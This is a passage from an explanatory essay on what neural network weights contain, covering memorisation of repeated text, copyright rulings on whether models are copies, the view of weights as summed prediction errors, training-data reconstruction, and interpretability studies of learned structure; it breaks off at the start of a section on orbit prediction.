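Repetition largely determines which texts take up that space. Training lowers the average loss, so storing a passage helps in proportion to how often the passage occurs. Suppose storing a passage reduces surprisal by 100 bits each time it occurs. The total reduction is 100 bits if the passage occurs once in the training data and 100,000 bits if it occurs 1,000 times, but the passage takes up the same amount of space in the weights either way. Storage can be very uneven even if it averages 0.002 bits per token. If one token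 in 10,000 received all the storage, each of those tokens would get about 19 bits, several times what a verbatim copy needs.

Experiments support this account. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates, extraction from large datasets fell to the rate for unseen text. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much junk text. The model's capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts that appeared 100 times, but only by a factor of 1.3 for facts that appeared 1,000 times. Marking the start of every useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one.

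The evidence about Harry Potter is more circumstantial. Lemley and Cooper compared the output with a British edition in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers have used for training. The model wrote American spellings, which suggests that it also learned the text from other copies. Llama 2 70B has as many weights as Llama 3.1 70B and trained on far less text, so it had more weights per token, yet it memorised less of these books. This would be surprising if the average number of weights per token determined how much a model memorises. More copies of the books in the larger dataset would explain the difference, but only someone with access to Meta's training data could check this.

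Lemley and Cooper also caution that nobody fully understands when and why models memorise. Published estimates of the memorised share of training data range from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the model, the data and the extraction method. Even for a single model, the share memorised from one set of books does not reliably predict the share memorised from another.

### Why rare cases may need memorising

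Repetition explains why models memorise famous books, but Vitaly Feldman also made a case for memorising examples that appear only once. His argument, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), applies to classifiers whose data come from many subgroups, a few common and most rare.

In a collection of 100,000 labelled photographs of birds, 20,000 might each show a species that appears nowhere else in the collection. From a single photograph, a learner can't distinguish a mistaken label from the only example of a rare species. If there are enough rare species, each of these 20,000 will make up about one in 100,000 future photographs, and together they will make up about a fifth. A learner that ignores single examples as possible noise will get most of that fifth wrong. If it memorises them all instead, it will store some mistaken labels but recognise many more of the rare birds.

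On this view, the ability to fit meaningless labels in the random-label experiment is not necessarily a defect, because a network that couldn't fit them would also struggle with rare cases that are labelled correctly. Brown and colleagues (2021) proved that, for some tasks, any sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly all the information in many of its training examples, including details that don't matter for the task.

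Feldman's argument is about what accuracy requires, but a network may lack the capacity to meet that requirement. Storing a bird's label takes only a few bits. A language model with 0.002 bits of capacity per training token can't store every sentence that appears once in its training data, so it should make more mistakes on rare facts than on common ones. Memorisation and learned structure are also hard to separate in the bird example, because the label comes from one photograph but is useful for classifying new photographs of the same species.

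### Whether a model is a copy

Two courts considered in November 2025 whether a model's weights can be a copy in the legal sense, and they reached opposite results.

The Munich regional court ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, against OpenAI. OpenAI's models had reproduced song lyrics in response to simple prompts, and the court concluded that the models contained the lyrics. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the court saw no need to settle how memorisation works in detail. According to another legal summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges considered it irrelevant that the lyrics take the form of probability values, because people can retrieve them. An appeal is pending at Munich's higher regional court. In 2026 the regional court ruled the same way against the music generator Suno. It compared the model to a JPEG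 or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (2025), a High Court case in London about the image generator Stable Diffusion, Justice Joanna Smith accepted that training on Getty's photographs had changed the model's weights. But she ruled that the finished model was not an infringing copy because it "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

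The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The law firm Burges Salmon points out that Getty never claimed Stable Diffusion stored its pictures. Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy anyway, because making it in Britain would have broken copyright law. The London court therefore had no evidence like the recited lyrics to explain. A key question in Getty's appeal is whether something must store a copy to count as an infringing copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

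American law has not yet settled whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. Lemley and Cooper propose deciding this work by work, according to how easily someone can extract each one. On this approach, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of the first Harry Potter book but not of *Sandman Slim*. (Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these lawsuits, though not at the time of writing.) The hard cases are works that come out only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, which their title calls probabilistic "copies". They lean towards saying that the model doesn't contain a copy of such a work. If the same prompt produces 999 other outputs, nobody would claim that the model had stored all of those in advance, and it seems odd to treat the thousandth differently.

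They also give the argument against their own view. The memorised passage may have a probability of one in 1,000 while each of the other outputs has one in 100 million, so a beam search may find it on the first attempt. How hard a work is to extract depends on the search method as well as the weights, so a model that contains no copy by this test today could contain one next year even if its weights don't change.

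## The view that weights accumulate prediction errors

Training can store information in a network's weights only by correcting the network's predictions. Each trained weight is its starting value plus all the corrections training made to it, and each correction came from a prediction error. The weights therefore seem to be a running total of past errors. This arithmetic is exact for plain gradient descent, so people can dispute only how much the total still has to do with the errors that went into it.

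### Where the sum comes from

Gradient descent, as the opening section explained, changes each weight in proportion to the error signal of the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit. The activation comes in because a slight rise in the weight from input j to output i raises that output by the same amount times the input x_j. For one step:

change in w_ij = η × e_i × x_j

Here η is the step size and e_i is the error signal at output i, the rate at which the loss would fall if that output rose. The same rule applies at every step t, so at the end of training

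w_ij = starting value + η × Σ_t e_i(t) × x_j(t)

The error signal at a language model's output, the target minus the predicted probability, follows from how the model computes probabilities. It gives each token a score z_i and sets the token's probability to p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k). If token c came next, the loss in natural-logarithm units is

−log p_c = −z_c + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raising z_i increases the last term at rate p_i. If i is the correct token, raising z_i also lowers the term −z_c at rate 1. The error signal is therefore 1 − p_i for the correct token and −p_i for every other token.

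Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and "Paris" comes next. The error signal for "Paris" is 0.8, so training adds the current context vector, multiplied by 0.8 and the learning rate η, to the output weights for "Paris". When another token comes next, training subtracts the context vector in proportion to the probability that "Paris" received. Over the whole of training, the contexts that preceded "Paris" are added to these weights and the other contexts are subtracted. The errors only determine how much each context counts, so even in this formula the weights store a good deal of information about the contexts themselves.

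### One weight from start to finish

A minimal example has one weight and an input of 1, so the prediction equals the weight. The weight starts at 0, the target is 2 and the step size is 0.5. The loss is half the squared error, so the error signal is the target minus the prediction.

| Step | Prediction | Error | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
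| 4 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the limit, the errors add up to 4. Half of that is 2, which is the correct prediction, so the error is then zero. The weight's value can therefore be described either as its past errors or as the answer.

Describing the weight by its target is more informative than describing it by its errors, because different errors can lead to the same weight. If the weight starts at 5, the errors are −3, −1.5, −0.75 and so on, the corrections total −3, and the weight again approaches 2. If it starts at 0 with a step size of 1, it reaches 2 after a single error of 2. Someone who had only the final weight could read the target from it, but not the errors.

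Errors of opposite sign also cancel, like those from the unpredictable "heads" and "tails" in the opening section, so the sum keeps only what the errors have in common. Once the weights have settled, adding the errors from a million more balanced pairs would not change the total.

### A layer as a memory of its training

The same sum can also describe how a layer responds to a new input. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, write the output of a layer with starting weights W₀ in a form equivalent to

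output(x) = W₀x + η × Σ_t (x_t · x) × e_t

The dot product x_t · x measures how similar a past input x_t is to the present input x. The layer's output is the response of the starting weights plus a sum of past error signals, each weighted by this similarity. An input at right angles to every training input would get only the response of the starting weights. The underlying mathematics dates from 1964, when researchers applied it to the perceptron, an early neural network.

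Irie and colleagues used this "dual form" to trace predictions back to training examples. They trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits and recorded all 384,000 inputs that each layer received. For each test image, they computed its similarity to every recorded input and added up the scores for each digit. When the network classified an image correctly, the digit with the highest total matched its answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. When the network was wrong, the last layer's highest total matched the wrong answer 60% of the time and the true digit 21%. The scores therefore reflect something about how the network reaches its answers, including the wrong ones.

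They also trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles. For a passage about a warship beginning "Her principal role", the most similar training passages were about other warships, with phrases such as "Her main battery guns". A sentence about the singer Nina Simone with the same structure ("Her first hit song") was not among them. This example is hand-picked, but it suggests that the similarity depends partly on subject matter.

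However, these scores leave out the error signals. When the researchers multiplied each score by the size of its error signal, they found no consistent pattern, perhaps because size doesn't capture direction. The experiments are therefore decent evidence that a network's predictions depend on similar training examples, but much weaker evidence about stored errors.

Later corrections can interfere with earlier ones. In another experiment, Irie and colleagues trained a network on digits and then on pictures of clothing, and its accuracy on digits fell from 97% to 45%. It classified one clear "1" as a "3", apparently because the image resembled dresses, which had the label 3 in the clothing data. In the dual form, the digits and their error signals are still in the sum. The researchers remark that nothing is "forgotten" in this form, since leaving out the clothing terms would restore the old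 accuracy.

The dual form needs the separate inputs and errors from training, but the weights contain only their total. Many different sets of inputs and errors would add up to the same weights, so the separate values have to be recorded during training. For the digit network, the recorded inputs came to roughly 920 million numbers, compared with about 1.3 million weights. The method therefore can't analyse a network that somebody else has already trained.

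The identity also holds only for one layer at a time. At each training step, a deeper layer's inputs were activations that the layers below computed with weights that have since changed. Its error signals depended in the same way on the weights of the layers above. Adding up the terms for each layer therefore doesn't express the whole network as a simple sum over training texts.

### Nested Learning and "surprise"

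Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) make the boldest version of the claim in *Nested Learning*. They describe backpropagation, the procedure that computes the error signals, as an associative memory, a system that links keys to values. In their account, the keys are a layer's inputs and the values are its error signals. They write that networks learn by "memorizing how surprising their predicted outputs are".

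Their argument rewrites one step of gradient descent as a choice of new weights W that minimises

−(Wx) · e + (1/2η) × ‖W − W_old‖²

The first term favours weights whose response to x points along the error signal e, and the second penalises moving far from the old weights. The best compromise is to add η × e × x to the old weights, which is ordinary gradient descent. The new description therefore adds no predictions about trained weights.

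This view is also easier to defend for a single update than for a finished network. Each update changes the layer's response to x in proportion to the error, but the response afterwards also includes everything that was there before. After training, the weight that started at 5 gives a response of 2 to the input 1, which is the target. Its present error is zero and its past errors were all negative, so the response doesn't equal any of them.

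This is because, as Behrouz and colleagues point out, the current weights help to produce each error, whereas the values in an ordinary associative memory exist before they are stored. In the table above, each correction makes the next error smaller. If the errors had been fixed in advance at 2, the weight would have grown by 1 at every step without limit.

The word "surprise" can also mislead here, because Behrouz and colleagues use it to mean the gradient, which has a direction, rather than surprisal, which is a single number.

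Training often uses a memory of recent errors, but this memory is separate from the weights. With a method called momentum, the training program keeps a running average of past gradients and uses it to update the weights. Behrouz and colleagues calculate that, at a common setting, gradients from more than about 43 steps back contribute less than 1% of the average. The network doesn't need this average to make predictions.

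The idea has been useful for designing models. *PROTEUS* (Bayat, Behrouz and colleagues, 2026) treats weights and other internal states as memories, and unlocks a model's memory in stages so that early text can't fill it. This improved several models on language and long-text tasks. However, these improvements don't establish what an ordinary network's weights contain, and *PROTEUS* doesn't rely on the full theory.

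### Adam and weight decay

Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. Most use AdamW, which changes the sum in two ways.

The "Adam" part keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. Each update is the first average divided by the square root of the second, according to the formula in *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of training methods. A weight whose gradient is always 0.001 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradient is always 10. The final weights are still the starting values plus all the updates, but an update is no longer the error signal times the input, and it loses much of the information about the size of the errors.

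The "W" in AdamW stands for weight decay, which shrinks every weight, including what earlier updates contributed to it, by a small fraction at each step. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset size* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024) shows that the weights become a moving average of the updates in which recent ones count more. If each step removes 0.1% of a weight, for example, 37% of an update remains after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The starting values fade at the same rate.

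Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, measured what this does to language models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights. After training each model, they computed its loss on every training batch in the original order. The models did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen. The loss was lowest on later batches, though often not on the very last ones, by which point the step size had become tiny.

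They then trained models with 610 million weights on 50 billion tokens each, placing 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text in a different tenth of training for each model. The models predicted code best when this text came at the point in training where the loss curve had been lowest. So the curve also indicates at what point in training data has the most lasting effect.

Decay explains only part of the fading. Bergsma and colleagues could predict the curves well only after adjusting for how far training had progressed. They explain that an early update suited the weights at the time, and as the other weights change, it can remain in the total but stop helping with the text it came from. Early training still matters, because every later error depended on the weights it produced.

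### Recovering training images from the weights

In some small classifiers, the final weights do reveal individual training examples. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify 500 small photographs as animals or vehicles. They then recovered dozens of the photographs using only the final weights and the known range of pixel values. The recovered images were slightly noisy but easy to recognise.

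Their method relies on what happens when training continues long after the network has classified every example correctly. The loss on an example then shrinks roughly exponentially with its margin, the network's score in favour of the right answer. An example with a margin of 10 produces an error signal about 22,000 times larger than one with a margin of 20. Nearly all further corrections come from the examples with the smallest margins, and these gradually determine the direction of the weights. In the limit, and up to an overall scale,

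weights = Σ_i λ_i × y_i × g(x_i)

Here y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and g(x_i) lists how much the network's score for image x_i changes with each weight. The coefficient λ_i can be nonzero only for images with the smallest margin.

This sum is much more informative than the sum over training steps because it has one term per image instead of one per step, it doesn't include the starting weights, and g depends on the final weights, which the attacker has. Haim and colleagues could so search for images and coefficients that satisfy the equation. Each of the network's roughly 4 million weights gave one equation, while the 500 photographs contain only about 1.5 million pixel values. The photographs they recovered well were those at the margin, as the theory predicts.

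To recover training examples, Haim and colleagues passed through the whole training set a million times and started the first layer's weights very close to zero. Larger training sets made recovery harder. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues, 2023) later removed the need for tiny starting weights by using weight decay. With weight decay, the weights stop changing when the pull of the remaining errors balances the decay.

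With a target of 2 and a decay strength of 0.1, the single weight settles at about 1.82, where the remaining error of about 0.18 is 0.1 times the weight. The weight is therefore exactly the remaining error divided by 0.1. In a larger network, each example contributes to the weights in proportion to its remaining error, and Buzaglo and colleagues found that examples with a high loss were easier to reconstruct. The weights here do equal a sum of errors, but these are the errors the finished network still makes. The formula doesn't include the history of corrections made during training.

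The number of classes also mattered. Buzaglo and colleagues obtained good reconstructions of 101 images when a network was trained on 500 images in ten classes, and of 40 when the 500 images were in two classes. They still recovered some images from a much wider network trained on 5,000.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, doubt that the weights alone are enough to reconstruct the training data. They prove that infinitely many false training sets also satisfy the equations, so an attacker who knows nothing about the data can't tell which set is real. One way to construct a false set is to replace an image with two copies shifted in opposite directions, as long as both activate the same neurons and keep the same class. If the training images leave some directions of the input space unused, the false images can be arbitrarily far from the real ones. In experiments,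 searches that began further from the real data ended further from it, so knowing the range of pixel values had helped the earlier attacks more than it seemed.

The two groups also disagree about whether longer training makes a network easier to attack. Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks they trained for longer, while Refael and colleagues argue that networks closer to the theoretical limit are harder to attack. Both may be right, because the effect of longer training could depend on whether the attacker knows roughly what the images look like.

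*ImpMIA* (2025) reports that, in practice, the equations can also help to test whether a given image was in the training set of other kinds of network. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) analyses margins under two training methods that are more practical. Pretrained language models are still far from meeting the theory's conditions. They are trained on most texts only a few times and their loss never gets close to zero, so there is little reason to expect a few margin examples to determine their weights.

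### How far a surprising text spreads

The probability a model assigns to a text before training on it can predict how learning that text will affect the rest of the model. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini model to write 1,320 short texts, ranging from plain facts to nonsense. Each contained one of twelve keywords. One text associated joy with the colour vermilion.

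The researchers trained language models on each text separately, usually by including it in 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other material. They measured how much more probable the keyword had become in unrelated sentences on the same theme. After training on the text about joy, a model would give vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water, sand and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this "priming". Priming was much weaker when the theme was different, for example when a prompt asked about a country instead of a colour. We would expect this from the dual form, because a correction should affect similar inputs most.

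The best predictor of priming was the probability the model had given the keyword before training. The keyword spread to other sentences when that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and spread very little when it was higher. The pattern held in the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama model families. Showing a model the text three times was enough to produce the pattern, even with 20 batches between presentations.

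Sun and colleagues tested whether the keyword's improbability caused the priming by adding intermediate explanations that made the keyword less surprising to the 48 texts that caused the most priming. The models still learned the original texts, but priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other two models. In another test on PaLM 2, discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut priming by a median of 96% and left memorisation largely intact. The weight changes that spread the keyword were therefore surprisingly separable from those that taught the model the text.

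The obvious explanation is that a more surprising token produces a larger error signal, but the formula for the output layer doesn't support it. A keyword with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has an error signal of 0.999, and one with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has 0.99999. Their surprisals are quite different, at about 10 and 17 bits, yet the first push on the keyword's score is almost the same. The total change needed to learn the text is larger for the rarer keyword, and in PaLM 2 priming did rise along with memorisation. In Llama and Gemma it did not, and Sun and colleagues say that the mechanism still eludes them. (How useful surprising tokens are as training material is a separate question.)

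Whatever the mechanism, the lasting effect of the error is a changed set of predictions, some of them wrong. The model assigns a higher probability to the keyword "vermilion" than before, but the new weights don't record that it was once unexpected.

### Predictive coding

Sun and colleagues compare their result to the hippocampus, a part of the brain where surprise helps trigger the storage of new memories. This comparison is about when learning happens, while the theory of predictive coding deals more directly with where a brain might keep its predictions and errors.

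In a well-known version from 1999, Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed that higher areas of the visual cortex send predictions down to lower areas. Neurons in the lower areas compare these predictions with the activity that arrives and send back the difference, which is the error. The connections between areas determine the predictions, while the error is a pattern of neural activity that fades as the higher areas adjust. If the same errors keep returning, the connections slowly change until the predictions improve.

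In this model, as in a network layer, the update to a connection has the form of an error multiplied by an activity. The connections are therefore also a sum of past errors times past activities. Rao and Ballard still treated them as a model of the visual world, because the connections generate predictions.

Predictive coding differs from a language model mainly in what its activity represents. In predictive coding, some neurons signal errors whenever the brain perceives something, whether or not it learns from them. A standard language model computes error signals only during training. When someone uses it, its activations carry the intermediate steps of a prediction, and the program running it doesn't compare that prediction with a correct answer.

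## The view that weights hold learned structure

Many researchers see the weights of artificial networks as a model of the world, which is how Rao and Ballard saw the brain's connections. On this view, the trained weights contain reusable procedures and models of whatever produced the data, and the network runs them to make its predictions.

### A network that learned to add

The best-understood example is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained it to add modulo 113, where sums wrap round at 113 as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen questions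 rose to nearly 100%.

By then the network was treating numbers as angles, so that adding two numbers meant adding two turns of a circle:

1. The input weights convert a number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. They do the same for b.
2. The middle layers combine these values into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
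3. The output weights give every possible answer c a score of cos(w(a+b−c)). The correct answer scores 1, the maximum. Wrapping round takes no extra work, because a full turn leaves an angle where it was.
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies.

This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would not separate the correct answer well from the wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as high as the correct answer's score of 1. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct answer totals 5.

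The five frequencies account for nearly all of the weights from the middle layer to the scores. This pattern could still be a by-product, so Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network relied on it. Each frequency has a sine and a cosine part, which makes ten directions in the middle layer's activations. When the researchers removed these ten directions, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. When they kept the ten and removed everything else, the loss halved. This suggests that the procedure accounted for all of the network's useful computation and that the remaining activity slightly worsened its predictions.

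They could also track how the procedure developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and made no use of the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, removing those frequencies worsened performance on the training questions more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses barely changed. The procedure was therefore developing while the network still failed on new questions. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and test accuracy rose sharply.

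The training loss was close to zero both before and after the networks changed from memorised answers to a procedure, so it doesn't indicate which one the weights hold. Prediction error alone doesn't explain the change, because with this much data the networks never generalised without weight decay or some other restraint on the weights. Weight decay favoured the procedure because it needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do.

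Later work found related procedures in other tasks and networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis to other group operations, the mathematical family that includes modular addition. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) found the same method in a network that reads its inputs one at a time, and confirmed by altering the weights that accuracy depends on the frequencies. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), however, different training settings can produce different circuits, and simpler networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 here. The paper proposes a more abstract algorithm that all these networks share. Whether two networks have learned the same structure therefore depends on how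 abstractly one describes it.

### Hidden states of the source

Most data don't come from a rule as simple as addition. A more general claim is that a network trained only to predict will learn to track the hidden state of the process that produces its data. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each move.

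One such process repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. Someone who starts reading partway through and sees "00" can work out that the first 0 was the random digit, so the next digit must be 1. In general, an ideal reader keeps a probability for every hidden state and updates it after each token. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For one process the researchers studied, the possible beliefs form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales. They trained a transformer on text from this process and fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe recovered the fractal, including for inputs not used in the fitting. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern disappeared, so the fitting alone had not produced it.

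A second process produces two random bits and then their exclusive-or. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the next-token prediction after the first bit is the same in both cases. But the third bit depends on the first, and the network represented the two cases differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions. The researchers had to combine activations from all the layers to see this, since the last layer only has to represent the next prediction.

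Beliefs change with every token, so they are held in activations, and the weights would hold the rule for updating them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) traced part of this rule to attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Attention builds an intermediate pattern in which older tokens count for less, and the final layer's output then matches the ideal beliefs.

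Networks also seem biased toward representing the world as separate parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes at once and combined their outputs into a single token, one of 432. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 242 dimensions, while tracking the five processes separately takes 10. The network's activations came to occupy about 10. The researchers then made the processes slightly dependent on one another, so tracking them separately lost some information. Networks still began by representing the processes separately, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually.

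Evidence from natural text is thinner. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary-looking documents while a hidden variable slightly biased its word choice. The variable had eight possible values arranged in a ring, and at each token it had a 5% chance of moving to a neighbouring value. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million weights on these documents. A probe of the new model's activations correctly identified the variable's current value 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer who knew the whole set-up.

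A second model, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any other value at random, reached 52%, so most of the first model's success comes from recognising the eight biases. The ring is better evidence of structure. Out of 2,520 possible circular orders, the true order fitted the first model's activations best but ranked in the middle for the second model.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for belief states in Gemma-2-9B, an ordinary language model whose hidden variables nobody knows. In five of 13 candidate groups of internal features, the combined features predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three random groups passed this test. Only one of the five, which seems to track grammatical person, also clearly affected the model's text when Levinson altered it. Its score was not far above that of the best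 random group, and Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Probes read activations, so they reveal little about which weights perform the computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) supports a more direct approach, reasoning that if gradient descent stores mechanisms in the weights, researchers should look for them there.

Learned structure is hard to identify because weights don't come in labelled parts, and a table of weights can be written as a sum of simpler tables in endless ways. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which looks for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, point out two practical problems with the method. Every part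 takes as much memory as the whole network, and the user has to guess in advance how many parts an input needs.

Their own method splits each table of weights into "rank-one" pieces, each of which responds to a single pattern in its input and adds a single pattern to the output. For every input, a small helper network estimates the importance of each piece on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then shrinks the pieces by random amounts. It can shrink a piece of importance 0 by any amount, including removing it entirely, but it leaves a piece of importance 1 unchanged. Training adjusts the pieces and the estimates to keep the network's output nearly the same despite the shrinking, and it penalises high importance. A piece should therefore keep a high rating only if the output depends on it. In toy networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms.

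In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a newer version of the method to a language model with 67 million weights. Besides removing supposedly unimportant pieces at random, this version searches for the most harmful way to remove them. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. A test that only removed them together would therefore wrongly rate both as unimportant.

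The method found about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs about 205 for an average token. Many have recognisable functions. For example, two pieces in one attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The researchers also traced how the model closes brackets and chooses between pronouns such as "his" and "her". They changed its predictions about emotions by editing the weights by hand.

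The decomposition is still approximate. Keeping only the pieces rated above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The search for harmful removals made the output differ from the original by 0.8 nats after 20 steps and by 25 nats after 160, so some pieces that the method rates as unimportant must matter in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues reasonably argue that a good decomposition need not survive every possible attack, but this leaves open how much damage is acceptable.

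They also say that one must first accept that realistic networks have distinct mechanisms. The method would produce pieces for any network, so finding them is weak evidence of such mechanisms. Stronger evidence is that so few pieces are needed at a time and that editing them has the expected effect.

### A map instead of a lookup table

Arbitrary facts, such as the capitals of countries, have no rule behind them, so a lookup table seems the obvious way to store them. In a simple version, each item gets a random vector Φ, and a table of weights W records which items go together:

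score(u, v) = Φ(u) · W Φ(v)

The score is high only for pairs that occurred together in training, and the vectors themselves contain no information about how items are related.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* that networks often instead move the vectors of related items close together, forming a kind of map. The score for items u and v is then roughly the dot product of their vectors, Φ(u) · Φ(v). Suppose a network learns that A is linked to B and B to C, and places their unit vectors at angles of 0°, 30° and 60°. The linked pairs each score 0.87, and A and C score 0.5 even though no training example linked them.

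The researchers showed that neural networks can use such relations. They built star-shaped graphs of arbitrary links, with many separate branches of equal length running out from a centre and up to 50,000 points in all. They trained a transformer on every individual link and, for 75% of the branches, also trained it to name the first point on the route from the centre to the branch's far end. It could then name the first point on the remaining branches with up to 100% accuracy, even for routes as long as ten steps.

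A lookup table would make this very hard to learn. The transformer would have to look up the point before the end, then the point before that, and so on, all within a single prediction. Training gave it feedback only on the final answer, so it would not reinforce a chain of lookups that was nearly right, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with length. When the researchers froze the vectors at random values, which rules out a map, models failed at the task. With a map, the transformer only has to pick whichever first point lies closest to the end point. The researchers found that points on the same branch did lie close together.

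The map appeared even when the researchers trained the networks only on individual links, so the questions about routes didn't cause it. Lack of space didn't cause it either, since on small examples the same networks could store all the links as a lookup table if their vectors were frozen. The map also isn't easier for training to find. On one small star, a lookup table formed within two training steps, while the map took about a hundred. In a much simpler network, the researchers traced the map to training's tendency to favour large-scale patterns in the links, but they haven't yet explained why it forms in transformers.

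Someone could work out everything in the map from the links, but the map lets a network with limited computing power use distant relations in one step. The larger patterns in Finzi and colleagues' cellular automaton offer a similar advantage. The finding also makes stored data harder to separate from learned structure, because the network memorises arbitrary links but stores them in a form that supports new inferences. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this could make single facts harder to edit or remove, and could produce false associations. So far the evidence comes from artificial tasks like this one.

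### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

A language model can do arithmetic without having learned anything as tidy as the addition network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined how four language models, including Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, answer short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". About 200 neurons in each middle and later layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to produce most of the correct answers.

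Most of these neurons followed narrow rules. One responded to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when an operand was even or fell within a certain range. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them slightly raise the score of 158, which ends up highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

They tested it by switching off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts the rule applied to, and by less on other prompts. In Pythia, a model whose developers published copies from throughout its training, switching off 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage the researchers examined. The rules also built up gradually, with no sign of the change seen in the addition network, where a better method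 replaced an earlier one.

This is good evidence that these models had not learned a general algorithm such as column addition. It doesn't show that they had memorised sums, since each rule applies to many sums, including ones the model may never have seen. Like these models, the addition network has no single component that determines the answer. Each of its five frequencies favours a set of answers, and the correct answer gets the highest total. But those frequencies follow one formula that works for every pair of numbers, while the rules in Llama 3 overlap untidily and sometimes fail.

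Nikankin and colleagues point out that their models process a number such as 226 as a single token, so the models never receive the separate digits that column addition uses. Models that process one digit at a time might learn a different method. All four models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the result describes one way of doing arithmetic, not a limit on what networks can learn.

### Orbits without gravitation

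Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a network that predicts orbits would learn the force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' positions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

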